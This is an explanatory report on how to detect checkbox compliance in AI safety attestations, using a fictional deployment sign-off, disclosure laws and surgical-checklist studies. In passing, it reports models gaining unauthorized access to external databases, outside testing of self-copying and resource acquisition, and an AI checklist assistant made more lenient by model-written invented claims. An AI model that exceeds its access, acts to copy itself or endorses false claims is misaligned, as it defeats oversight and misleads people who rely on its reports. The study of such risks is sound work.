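# Detecting Checkbox Compliance in AI Safety Sign-offs and Attestations

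## What AI safety sign-offs say and who relies on them

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, put safeguards around them, and keep written records of both. Some of those records are attestations, which are signed statements that something is true or has happened, made for others to rely on. A sign-off is a named person's recorded approval for a step, such as deploying a model, to go ahead.

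A sign-off or attestation is worth no more than the work behind it. Checkbox compliance means completing a required form without doing the work it reports, or doing that work only in name. The result can look exactly like an honest form. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, trace the difficulty of telling the two apart to an information gap. The people who carry out a company's safety rules know whether they followed them, but almost nobody else does, including customers, governments, and the company's own board, senior managers and staff on other projects.

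### One attestation, entry by entry

The form below, the company Larkfield, and the people who signed are fictional. The form's entries cover subjects common in safety frameworks, which are companies' published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models.

| No. | Entry | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and version for release | Larkfield 3, build 7, frozen November 5, 2026 |
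| 2 | Evaluations that the safety framework requires | All 14 complete |
| 3 | Dates of the evaluations | November 2–6, 2026 |
| 4 | Version evaluated | Build 7, in all 14 evaluations |
| 5 | Test environment isolated from the internet and from company systems throughout | Yes |
| 6 | Result | No capability threshold reached |
| 7 | Safeguards switched on, and tested, in the release version | Yes |
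| 8 | Second reviewer, with no part in the testing | R. Adeyemi; read all results on November 9, 2026 |
| 9 | Open safety issues | None |
| 10 | Departures from the safety framework | None |
| 11 | Declaration | "The entries above are accurate and complete." L. Moreau, head of evaluations, November 9, 2026 |
| 12 | Approval | Release to the public. T. Brandt, head of deployment, November 9, 2026 |

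Moreau ran the tests and filled in the first ten entries. Entry 1 identifies the frozen build that the form covers, which is a saved version of the model that nobody changes afterwards. Without this entry, the others could describe a different model from the one customers get.

In entries 2 to 4, Moreau claims that certain events took place. Evaluators typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse the responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. "All 14 complete" means only that each evaluation ran to its end, not that the results were reassuring or that fourteen evaluations are enough. The dates place the work in a particular week, and entry 4 links the results to the build that Larkfield is about to release. That link matters because developers may keep changing a model while testers are still working on an earlier copy.

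Entry 5 concerns isolation, which had to hold for five days, and Moreau's single "yes" covers every machine and every hour of the week. Models under test often have tools for running code, and isolation means that they cannot use those tools to reach the internet or the company's own systems. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists unauthorized access to external databases among the things that models have already done.

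Entry 6 is a judgement. A capability threshold is a level of ability, for instance at helping someone build a biological weapon, at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Moreau had to decide whether the test results fell above or below that level, and two honest people could disagree about it. Entry 7 contains two claims, that the safeguards are on in the version customers will use and that somebody tested them there. One can be true without the other. Entry 8 is true only if Adeyemi took no part in the testing and read all the results, not a summary.

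The two "None" answers are informative only if someone checked. If nobody at the company logs safety issues, Moreau could write "None" in entry 9 every time without lying.

Entry 11 is the attestation proper, in which Moreau takes responsibility for everything above it. In entry 12, the sign-off, Brandt claims very little about the tests and permits the release based on what Moreau wrote.

The form looks unremarkable, though three of its entries cannot all be true.

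### Four kinds of document

Larkfield's form is in the middle of a chain of paperwork, above the **internal checklists** that engineers and evaluators fill in as they work. A team lead may initial these checklists, and their readers are colleagues and whoever compiles the sign-off. Companies rarely publish them, so the nearest public example comes from outside evaluators. Several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions and includes questions about how an evaluation was done and about conflicts of interest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, published its answers for OpenAI's Astra model. According to NPR, the disclosure records that OpenAI agreed to five business days of testing, that SecureBio got four, and that AEF-1 puts the time an independent evaluation often needs at 20 or more. Such an entry is useful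 because it is awkward for both parties, but a developer's own checklist may be more or less frank than an evaluator's form.

Safety or evaluation staff write a **deployment sign-off**, like the one printed above, and a senior person signs it. The teams that release the model rely on it, as do the managers and directors who will answer for the release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee decides whether to deploy. The framework shows who is supposed to approve a release, but not what those people had read when they approved a given model.

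A **system card** is the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-4, from March 2023, is an early example, and it included outside testing of whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. Staff from many teams contribute, and the card usually goes out under the company's name with no individual's signature. Its readers include customers, developers who build products on the model, researchers, the public and competitors. Homewood and colleagues point out that some companies, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk partly by what their rivals have deployed, so an error in one company's card could lead another company to relax its precautions. The cards can also give little detail about testing methods. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, told NPR that transparency is "quite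 poor overall right now".

The last type is the **statement to a regulator**. Legal and policy staff tend to write these statements from the other documents, an authorised person submits them for the company, and officials rely on them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models, by default every three months. The state keeps these summaries confidential and exempts them from public-records requests, so outsiders cannot compare them with the system card, though the state can.

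Higher-level documents repeat ticks made at the lowest level. Suppose one of the fourteen evaluations crashed halfway and a tired engineer marked it complete. Moreau copies "complete" into entry 2, Brandt approves it, the system card reports a full set of required evaluations, and the summary for the state repeats the card. Four documents now agree, but this is no further evidence that the evaluation was completed, since they all rely on the same tick.

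### Duties to publish and attest, as of December 2026

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes in a comparison of state laws. Its heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had, with their affiliates, over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Such a company must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. Before or when it deploys a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises:

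- its assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework, and their results;
- how far outside evaluators took part;
- what else it did to fulfil the framework for that model.

A system card that contains this information satisfies the duty. Catastrophic risk roughly means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

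The report needs no signature and names no responsible officer. It carries the weight of an attestation because the law forbids a large developer from making "materially false or misleading" claims about how it has carried out its framework or whether it has followed it. The California Legislature exempted statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If Larkfield's system card repeated entry 5 and the test machines turned out to have had internet access, Moreau's sincerity alone would not meet the exemption. Whether the statement was reasonable would depend largely on whether anyone had checked the network. The statute also allows a company to redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, if it keeps the unredacted text for five years.

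Ziosi calls the whole approach "trust but verify". Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies get the power to verify their claims. Disclosure is further along than verification. Companies have had to publish since January, but the same report lists a stronger system for evaluation and assessment among the things California still has to build.

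New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, is not yet in force as of December 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on March 27, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats almost word for word California's duties to publish a framework, comply with it and not mislead. It also requires every large developer to file a disclosure statement with the state. The statement's title could mislead readers, because the form requires only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, and a developer can complete it without having tested a model. Developers send safety information to the state separately, in summaries of risk from internal use, which under current guidance are due within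 30 days of the end of each quarter. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the registration portal is already open, and large developers operating in the state have until January 1 to register. Illinois has a similar law that starts on the same day and also requires independent audits.

Congress could still override some of this. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) listed an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement among the attempts to override state AI laws, but it listed no statute. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would restrict new obligations on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, though one of its sponsors now wants stricter state rules to survive.

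In the European Union, the AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 gives them a way to show that they meet those duties. The code's transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form with fields that include the model's design, training data, computing use and intended uses. The form marks which items are for developers who build on the model and which are available to authorities on request. The safety and security chapter covers only models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Signatories with such a model submit a Model Report to the European AI Office, the body within the European Commission that supervises these models. The report describes their evaluations and safeguards and justifies the decision to release. This is closer to Larkfield's form than anything in the American statutes, because the company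 has to argue to an official that releasing the model was acceptable. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce the providers' duties from August 2, 2026.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the White House accord of September 29, 2026 as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers: technical and operational controls, an internal team that checks whether they work, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method.

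Most of that had not happened by the start of December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on December 3, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance by the same day. Until then, a company that says it complies with the accord can mean little more than that it has signed it and made plans.

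### What an auditor means by a control that works

The accord takes its vocabulary from auditing, where a control is a specific policy, step or technical measure meant to reduce a risk. Larkfield's form mentions several: the isolated test environment in entry 5, the safeguards in entry 7, and the second reviewer in entry 8. An auditor can ask two separate questions about each one.

One question is whether the control is designed so that it would reduce the risk if people carried it out as written. For example, if a second reviewer who wasn't involved in the work has to read all the results, they could plausibly catch a misread score or a missing test. If the rule only requires them to read a one-page summary by the head of evaluations, they couldn't catch these errors even by following it faithfully, because the summary would leave out the missing test too.

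The other question is whether the control worked in practice over a period, which auditors call operating effectiveness. The auditor wants to know whether Adeyemi read the results of all fourteen evaluations on November 9, and whether reviewers did the same for every other release that year. One signed form is weak evidence about a single release. National Law Review advises developers to keep a file of evaluations, mitigation records, approvals and support for their public statements, and an auditor would need similar records to find out more than the signature shows.

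Accountants have long treated the design of controls and their operation as separate questions. In a SOC 2 examination, which many software companies buy to reassure their customers about security, a Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period of months. The same distinction applies easily to AI, but accountants examining a payroll system can draw on decades of agreement about which controls it should have, and no such agreement exists for testing a frontier model. External auditors under the accord are to assess whether a company's controls are functioning as intended. This is largely a question about operation, and for now the company itself decides what its controls are intended to do.

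Safety frameworks are seldom written as lists of controls, so a reviewer may have to translate them before checking compliance. Homewood and colleagues describe three options: use the framework's text as written, break it into controls and check whether the company has implemented each one, or break it into processes and check whether each reaches a target level of maturity. For Larkfield, a sentence such as "we evaluate models for dangerous capabilities before deployment" might become four controls: a fixed list of evaluations, a record of which build each one used, a rule that all of them must finish before approval, and a named person who confirms that they have. Translating the framework takes work and judgement, but it gives the reviewer something definite to check.

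All of this belongs to a compliance review, which checks whether a company followed its rules, while an adequacy review assesses whether the rules are good enough. For entry 2, a compliance reviewer checks whether the fourteen evaluations in Larkfield's framework ran to completion on build 7. An adequacy reviewer asks why there are fourteen, whether they would reveal a dangerous ability if the model had one, and whether the threshold in entry 6 is low enough to matter. Adequacy is easy to confuse with the design of a control. An auditor who examines design accepts the framework's aims and asks whether the second reviewer serves them, whereas an adequacy reviewer may conclude that the aims themselves leave too much risk.

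Larkfield could pass the first review and fail the second even if every entry on its form were true. The American state laws bear mainly on compliance. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it defines its thresholds and to follow that description, but it lets the company decide where to set them. A developer with a lax framework can therefore truthfully claim to follow it more easily than a developer with a strict one.

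## How a ticked box can be wrong, and how often it is

Entry 2 on Larkfield's form, "All 14 complete", could be wrong in four ways:

- A knowing falsehood: one of the evaluations never ran, and Moreau knew that when writing "complete".
- Token work: all 14 ran, but for one of them the team asked the model three easy questions and stopped.
- An honest mistake: one evaluation crashed halfway, and Moreau believed it had finished because an engineer had marked it complete.
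- Mislabelled work: the team ran 14 thorough evaluations, but swapped one that the framework names for a newer test on the same subject.

Knowing falsehoods and token work are checkbox compliance. Honest mistakes count too, because the definition depends on whether the work was done, not on what the signer believed, and a mistaken sign-off leaves the same gap in testing as a dishonest one. Mislabelled work does not count, because the team did real work with the same purpose as the test the framework names. The entry is still inaccurate, though, and could mislead a reader who cares about that particular test.

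Moreau's motive matters when Larkfield decides what to do about the error, and it may matter to a regulator. An auditor can seldom determine it from the test logs, because they have the same gap whether Moreau knowingly skipped the evaluation or wrongly thought it had run. The auditor would also need evidence of what Moreau knew, such as a message reporting the crash.

One entry can also be a lie by one person and a mistake by another. Moreau filled in entry 8, which reports that R. Adeyemi read all the results. If Adeyemi only skimmed a few and told Moreau that the reading was finished, then Adeyemi did token work and lied about it. Moreau made an honest mistake, and so did Brandt, who relied on the form to approve the release. When a form passes through many approvals, it can be false even though almost everyone signed it in good faith.

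### Borderline entries

Suppose an engineer runs an evaluation on Tuesday and fills in its checklist from memory on Friday. This isn't checkbox compliance, because the work was done, but the engineer may misremember settings and times. If the engineer also writes Tuesday's date beside the signature, they are knowingly giving a false date on an otherwise sound form.

The answer changes when completing the form is part of the work. The surgical safety checklist that the World Health Organization introduced in 2008 has three pauses for conversation: a sign-in before anaesthesia, a time-out before the first cut, and a sign-out before the patient leaves the room. The team is supposed to go through the items aloud, so that everyone hears them and anyone can object. But the observers in *Changes in safety climate and teamwork in the operating room* found that staff mostly completed the sign-in after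 the time-out. In most cases a nurse assistant handed the form to the nurse anaesthetists, who filled it in without the rest of the team. Every fact they ticked may have been correct, but the conversation before anaesthesia hadn't taken place and it was too late to have it. Timing matters in the same way for Larkfield's second review. If Adeyemi reads all the results three days after the release, Adeyemi has done the reading, but too late to stop the release.

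A reviewer who reads only a summary is harder to classify, because the classification depends on the wording of the entry and of the rule behind it. Entry 8, as worded, would be false if the reviewer had read only a summary. If the entry were "Results reviewed", the wording would be defensible but the review would still be token work. If Larkfield's rule required no more than reading a summary, the fault would lie in the rule.

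Thin work isn't token work if its limits are disclosed on the form. SecureBio, for instance, disclosed how little time it had to test OpenAI's Astra model, so readers can give the result less weight. The line between thin and token work isn't sharp, but one rough test is whether the person who wrote the requirement would recognise the work as an attempt to meet it.

### Why organisations drift into it

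An organisation can arrive at checkbox compliance without anyone deciding to fake a form. Managers add reasonable requirements one at a time and nobody adds up the hours they take, as happened with mandatory training in the US Army. Surgery has a small version of this problem. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) timed the checklist pauses in 45 operations in Copenhagen. The median time-out, which covers eight items, lasted 0.7 minutes, or about five seconds per item. That is long enough to confirm a name but not to discuss what might go wrong. AI researchers run short of time too. *ACL Ready* (Galarnyk, Routu and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers often fill out the checklist for language-processing conferences "at the last moment", when it can hardly influence the research.

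Ticked boxes become less reliable when nobody reads the form. An engineer who leaves the notes field blank for six months without hearing a complaint has learned that a careless entry saves an hour and has no consequences.

Approval often depends on the form being complete, and completeness is easy to check. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, attaches a checklist to every submission. Organisers reject a paper without the checklist before review, but a "No" answer is generally not grounds for rejection, according to the instructions reproduced in the appendix to *DUET* (2026), a paper on training language models. Accepting "No" answers is sensible because it removes much of the reason to lie. But requiring the checklist rewards authors just for including it, and a careless author can fill it in within a few minutes. The pressure to avoid a "No" is probably greater in a deployment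 sign-off, because an honest "No" in entry 2 could delay a release that the whole company is waiting for.

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) offered a more general explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society expects them, and that having these structures brings legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with the work. If the structures fit the work badly, the organisation can keep the two separate, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling, and relax its internal controls so that the mismatch causes no trouble. At an AI company, a policy team might write a sincere framework and engineers might sincerely test models in the way they find useful, while nobody compares the two. The company would look responsible to customers and officials, and an internal inspection could only damage that impression.

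*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, argued that auditing had spread far beyond company accounts, and that auditors who couldn't inspect the work itself examined the organisation's system for controlling it instead. This gave organisations a reason to produce whatever was easy to audit, usually records. If Power is right, the external auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House accord could lead those companies to produce more paperwork without doing more testing, unless the auditors examine the tests themselves.

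Both theories are easy to apply to any disappointing form after the fact, so we should specify what would count against them. Decoupling predicts that records will overstate the work more often than they understate it, especially where outsiders expect to see a procedure. If both errors were equally common, carelessness would be a better explanation. If an organisation closed the gap between its records and its work by redesigning its form while outside expectations stayed the same, the problem would look more like bad design than a need for legitimacy. The legitimacy motive can also be tested. Talking About Organizations' *Institutionalized Rules and Formal Structures*, a podcast's guide to the paper, proposes research on whether organisations that adopt more rules are more legitimate and more likely to survive. If they aren't, they have little to gain from keeping up appearances. Evidence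 that auditors of records regularly caused lasting improvements in the underlying work would count against Power's theory.

### Surgical checklists, recorded and observed

Some of the best numbers come from surgery, where researchers can watch an operation and then read the record of it. At a Copenhagen hospital, a nurse ticks 28 checklist items in the patient's electronic record. Møller and colleagues recorded video and sound in one gynaecological operating room there between August and October 2021. Three members of the research group rated the recordings, mostly in pairs, but one of them rated the last ten operations alone. On average, teams had completed 89% of the items according to the records and 47% according to the raters.

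The two sources differ much less on whether the pauses took place at all. Both show a sign-in and a time-out in every operation, and a sign-out in 93% of operations according to the records and 80% according to the video. A hospital that counted only pauses would have found little wrong. The individual items look very different:

| Item | Ticked in the record | Completed on video |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity verified at sign-in | 39 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
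| Procedure verified at sign-in | 45 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Need for preventive antibiotics addressed | 31 of 45 | 5 of 45 |
| Team members introduced themselves | 43 of 45 | 3 of 45 |
| Sterile surgical field confirmed | 40 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Needles, instruments and sponges counted at sign-out | 42 of 42 | 15 of 36 |

(The last row covers only the operations in which each source shows a sign-out.)

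Some of this gap is work that staff did but the raters didn't count. The raters counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right point in the operation. Staff had checked the anaesthesia machine and the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, but rarely said so. They had also counted the instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, but often too early for the sign-out, and an early count can't account for a sponge that the surgeon uses afterwards. Møller and colleagues leave open whether patients received antibiotics in the operations where nobody mentioned them. The share of items that nobody did in any form must therefore be smaller than the 42-point gap suggests, but the recordings don't show how much smaller.

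The direction of the errors is clearer, as the record shows a higher completion rate than the video for 24 of the 28 items, a lower rate for two, and the same rate for two. Carelessness alone should have produced more rows like the first one in the table, where nurses failed to tick a check that had taken place. Decoupling would explain why the record tends to overstate completion, but so would a more innocent cause, such as nurses assuming that colleagues have done their usual checks and ticking accordingly.

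Evidence from other hospitals is mostly similar. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes an audit by Salgado at an American hospital that had previously reported a compliance rate of 97.6%. Audio recordings showed that teams had precisely executed the checklist 73.6% of the time. The two figures may not cover the same operations, and "precisely" is a stricter standard than a hospital would normally apply to itself. In Britain, *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) examined a similar gap between the high compliance rates in hospital audits and the worse performance suggested by direct observation. Its observers attended 294 operations and noted whether the team communicated every point, whether everyone was present and whether they took an active part, none of which a tick can record well.

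Colorado's hospitals reported that surgical checklists were standard practice, but a statewide survey found inconsistent use. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) then collected 854 observations from trained team members in ten hospitals (*Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*). In Ontario, Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014) interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists and concluded that staff often recorded the checklist as complete when it wasn't (*Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*). Interviews can't show how often this happened, but they suggest that staff knew about the problem, which makes it hard to attribute all of it to honest mistakes.

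Some hospitals do much better. *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist* (Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues, 2019) found that teams in Basel completed almost all the items in 72 time-outs. Staff noticed the observers in 21% of the situations, so a few teams may have been more careful than usual. *No signs of check-list fatigue* covers 356 time-outs at three hospitals, where teams completed 95% of the mandatory items on average. The average was already 94% before the researchers introduced the extra briefing they were studying. Even a record with every box ticked would have overstated completion at these hospitals by only a few percentage points. Both results concern the time-out, however, whereas teams in Copenhagen sometimes skipped the sign-out altogether.

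A children's hospital in Texas provides the best evidence against a pessimistic reading of decoupling. Rogers, Kao and colleagues (2014), in *Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist*, studied its attempts to improve, and ECRI (2014), a patient-safety organisation, summarises the result: adherence rose from 30% to 96% of operations over two years. The hospital adapted the checklist to its own needs with help from the people who used it, clarified what each item meant, and standardised the way teams carried it out. Before that, it had expected surgeons to lead the checklist without ever specifying their role. It seems unlikely that outsiders had stopped expecting a checklist in the meantime, so at least in this hospital much of the problem was one of design. (Whether surgical checklists save lives is a separate question.)

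Compliance rates also depend heavily on what people count. In *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, the form was in 93% of patients' charts, but staff had ticked every item on only 22% of the forms. An annual report could give either number as "checklist compliance".

### Checklists on AI research papers

The closest comparable evidence in AI comes from research conferences. In 2024, the NeurIPS checklist had 15 questions, including whether the paper discusses its limitations, reports error bars and provides its code. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a GPT-4-based assistant that compared authors' answers with the text of their papers before submission. Authors volunteered 234 papers with their checklists, with some papers entered twice. Each time, the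 assistant marked between 8 and 13 of the 15 answers as needing improvement.

The assistant's flags do not show that more than half the answers were false, because it also flagged true answers with thin explanations and made errors of its own. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 were about inaccuracy, often because the assistant had overlooked something in the paper, and 14 were about excessive strictness. Of the 35 responses that described planned changes, 14 mentioned better explanations for checklist answers and only 2 mentioned correcting a wrong answer.

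Resubmissions are a little more informative. Authors sent 40 papers through the assistant a second time, and changed at least one answer in 22 of them. One of those 22 checklists had originally contained only placeholders, and most of the others had a single change. A changed answer may mean that the first one was wrong, or that the authors had since improved the paper. For example, three papers' answers on error bars changed from "No" to "Yes", which may mean the authors had added error bars. Goldberg and colleagues also found that an author could make the assistant more lenient by having an AI model rewrite the explanations, including with invented claims. An automated reader given only the form and the paper can't determine whether a well-written explanation describes something that happened.

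*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed 3,214 checklists from EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference that published the forms of all its accepted papers. The checklist has five lead questions and 18 follow-up questions. Authors who answer "No" to a lead question, such as whether they used or created datasets or other artifacts, shouldn't answer "Yes" to a follow-up about documenting them. In the main track, 281 of the 1,809 papers (15.5%) had at least one such contradiction. (The abstract gives 6% for all checklists, which doesn't match this count.) The rate was 18.1% in the Findings track, which takes papers with narrower contributions. Errors in extracting the answers from the forms are unlikely to explain much of this, since a manual check of 2,911 items found three.

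At least one answer in each contradictory pair is wrong, but you can't tell which from the pair alone. The authors may have documented their dataset carefully and then clicked the wrong box in the lead question. The 15.5% therefore measures careless form-filling, and it could differ greatly from the share of authors who left work undone.

Jinnath and Zhao also rated about 45% of main-track authors' reasons for answering "No" as inadequate because they were empty or no longer than ten words. Empty reasons are hard to defend, but "We used only public data" is five words long and might be a good reason. "Yes" answers have to cite a section of the paper, and Jinnath and Zhao found that some authors cited their limitations section as a discussion of risks when it covered only technical shortcomings. This is either token work or mislabelled work, depending on what the authors thought the question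 meant. These were examples, and they did not come from a systematic check of answers against the papers.

The audit in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) checks the work more directly. Authors fill in a row for each experimental figure or table in the main text, declaring "Yes", "Partial" or "No". An AI agent then follows the authors' instructions, runs the submitted code where it can, and compares the output with the published results. If something looks wrong, it drafts a query for the authors. It makes sense to query them before drawing a conclusion, because a failed run could belong to any of the four cases. The authors may never have tried the code, tried it on a single example, accidentally uploaded the wrong file, or supplied code for a slightly different experiment.

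### What carries over to AI companies

None of these rates is an estimate for AI companies. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of a developer's internal sign-offs with its test logs, and the rate could be lower or higher than in other fields. It could be lower because a company releases a major model only a few times a year, with many people watching, whereas a surgical nurse ticks the same boxes for patient after patient, which encourages habit. Evaluation software also usually leaves logs, so a false "complete" should be easier to find than a surgical check that was ticked but never spoken aloud. The rate could be higher because much more money depends on the release date than on a conference paper, and the evaluators may be under pressure from colleagues who want to launch.

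Legal penalties probably also change the mix of false entries. A researcher who fills in a checklist sloppily risks very little, while a large developer that makes a materially false claim about its framework can break California law. The penalties should deter knowing falsehoods more than honest mistakes. They also give whoever drafts the form a reason to prefer entries that are hard to prove false, such as "Results reviewed".

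The hospital results are a better guide to the direction of the error in AI sign-offs than to its size. Hospital staff had a reason to tick a box and little reason to leave it empty, and so does Moreau. An auditor should therefore expect a sign-off to overstate the work more often than it understates it. The Copenhagen results also suggest checking individual items, since a statement that a review took place can be true even if the reviewers skipped half of it.

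Small error rates add up over a long form, too. Suppose, for illustration, that each of Larkfield's 14 "complete" marks independently has a 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is then 1 − 0.98¹⁴, or about 25%. At 5% per mark, it is about 51%. Real errors tend to cluster, for instance when one tired engineer fills in several checklists, so fewer forms would contain an error, but those forms would contain more errors on average. Even so, an auditor who checks enough sign-offs from an honest company should expect to find some wrong ticks, and a single wrong tick is weak evidence that anybody lied.

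## Contradictions within a form and between a company's documents

Entries 1, 3 and 4 on Larkfield's form cannot all be true. Larkfield froze build 7 on November 5, but the evaluations began on November 2, and Moreau wrote that all 14 used build 7. Either the evaluations in the first three days used another version of the model, or one of the dates is wrong.

An auditor can find this contradiction without visiting Larkfield or seeing its records. Anyone who has the document can run an internal-consistency test, which compares entries with one another to find combinations that cannot all be true. A contradiction shows that at least one entry is wrong, but not which one.

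### Six tests on Larkfield's form

The last column of this table changes or adds to Moreau's answers so that the form fails each test.

| Test | Rule | Answers that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | No entry may rule out another | Entry 9 lists no open safety issues, but a note under entry 7 reads "one filter fix pending" |
| Order in time | A step that depends on another must come after it | Brandt approves the release on November 9, and one test result has the date November 10 |
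| Identity | All entries must concern the same version of the model | Entry 1 names build 7 and entry 4 names build 6 |
| Arithmetic | Counts, totals and percentages must agree | Entry 2 reports 14 evaluations, and the attached list has 13 |
| Capacity | The reported work must fit into the time people had | Adeyemi reads 19 hours' worth of results in one day |
| Paired questions | Two questions about one fact must get compatible answers | Entry 5 says the machines were isolated, and a later answer lists a download from the internet |

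The logic test depends on how the company uses its words. Larkfield's engineers might use "issue" only for a problem that has no agreed solution, in which case a problem with a pending fix isn't an open issue and the two entries are compatible. An auditor therefore needs the form's definitions before applying the rule. If the form has none, that is worth reporting too.

To check the order of events, the auditor first works out which steps need the result of an earlier one. Larkfield has to freeze the build before testing it, and Brandt needs the review before approving the release, but Adeyemi could start reading early results while later tests were still running. Entries 8, 11 and 12 are all dated November 9, so the form doesn't show whether Brandt waited for Adeyemi to finish. Adding clock times would fix this with almost no extra work.

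The identity test can miss differences that a version number doesn't capture. Evaluators might test build 7 with its safeguards off, to measure its most dangerous capabilities, while customers get build 7 with the safeguards on. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, which accompanied a coding model released in February 2026, provides a real example of a looser match. Two outside organisations, Irregular and Apollo Research, tested a "near-final, representative version" of the model. Red-teamers, people hired to defeat safeguards, tested the monitoring software while it was guarding earlier models. OpenAI disclosed all this and wrote that a newer model could change some of the red-teaming results, though probably not significantly. This isn't a contradiction, but readers have to take the company's word that the near-final version was representative.

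Checking the arithmetic takes the least judgement. Totals should equal the sum of their parts, and percentages should be possible given the sample size. If a company ran 14 evaluations, 86% or 93% of them could have been free of technical faults (12 or 13 out of 14), but not 90%.

The same system card passes this test in some places and fails it in one. The red-teamers spent 1,375 hours on one campaign and 2,151 on another, and the card correctly gives the total as 3,526. But OpenAI also writes that an older model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had solved a simulated break-in called Leaked Token, whereas the results table shows that this model failed and GPT-5.2-Codex passed. The overall pass rates match the table, at 60% for the older model (9 of 15 scenarios) and 53.33% for GPT-5.2-Codex (8 of 15), but someone may have calculated them from the table, in which case they are not an independent check.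 The contradiction is most likely an editing mistake, and it doesn't affect the new model's rating. Most contradictions in published documents are probably minor mistakes of this kind.

Capacity tests need an estimate from outside the form, such as how fast people read. Suppose each of Larkfield's 14 evaluations produced a 40-page report and a careful reader needs two minutes per page. Adeyemi would then have needed 18 hours and 40 minutes to read them all on November 9. At one minute per page, the reading would take 9 hours and 20 minutes, which is possible in a long day. Because the estimate is rough, only a large excess over the time available is useful evidence.

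A form's designer can build in a test by using paired questions about the same fact. Entry 5 asks whether the test environment was isolated "throughout". A later question could ask the signer to list every connection between a test machine and the internet. Someone who ticks "Yes" all the way down will probably slip up on the second question. The contradictory answers on the EMNLP checklists suggest that this works well against haste, but it is much weaker against a careful liar, who can see both questions and make the answers agree. Larkfield could make lying harder by sending the second question to the engineer who ran the machines. The wording also matters, because a double negative will trip up people who did the work.

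### The Army's 297 days of training

A well-known case of a failed capacity test comes from the US Army. *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), by Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College, cites an earlier count showing that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days.

The shortfall is 41 days. Even a commander who used every available day, and trained soldiers in nothing else, could have completed only about 86% of the requirement. Wong and Gerras inferred that commanders must either have admitted to their superiors that they hadn't complied or have submitted inaccurate reports. In discussions with officers, they found that units commonly reported compliance anyway. One officer said a squad would pick its smartest member to take a course nine times for the others, so that everybody had a certificate.

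The arithmetic may overstate the shortfall, because one exercise might satisfy two requirements at once. But the accounts officers gave Wong and Gerras make this overlap unlikely to explain all of it. The arithmetic also can't identify which training a unit skipped. And because Wong and Gerras relied on discussions with officers instead of a random sample of reports, their study gives no rate of false entries. They thought that many officers had signed so many impossible reports that they had become numb to the dishonesty.

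The capacity test carries over to AI companies quite well, since it needs only a list of required work and a count of people and days. The causes of the Army's time shortage carry over less well, because many separate offices imposed requirements on commanders who couldn't remove any of them, while an AI company writes most of its own safety framework and can shorten it. Release dates can still create the same shortage. SecureBio's disclosure about its tests of Astra is an example of a form in which the people filling it in admit they were short of time.

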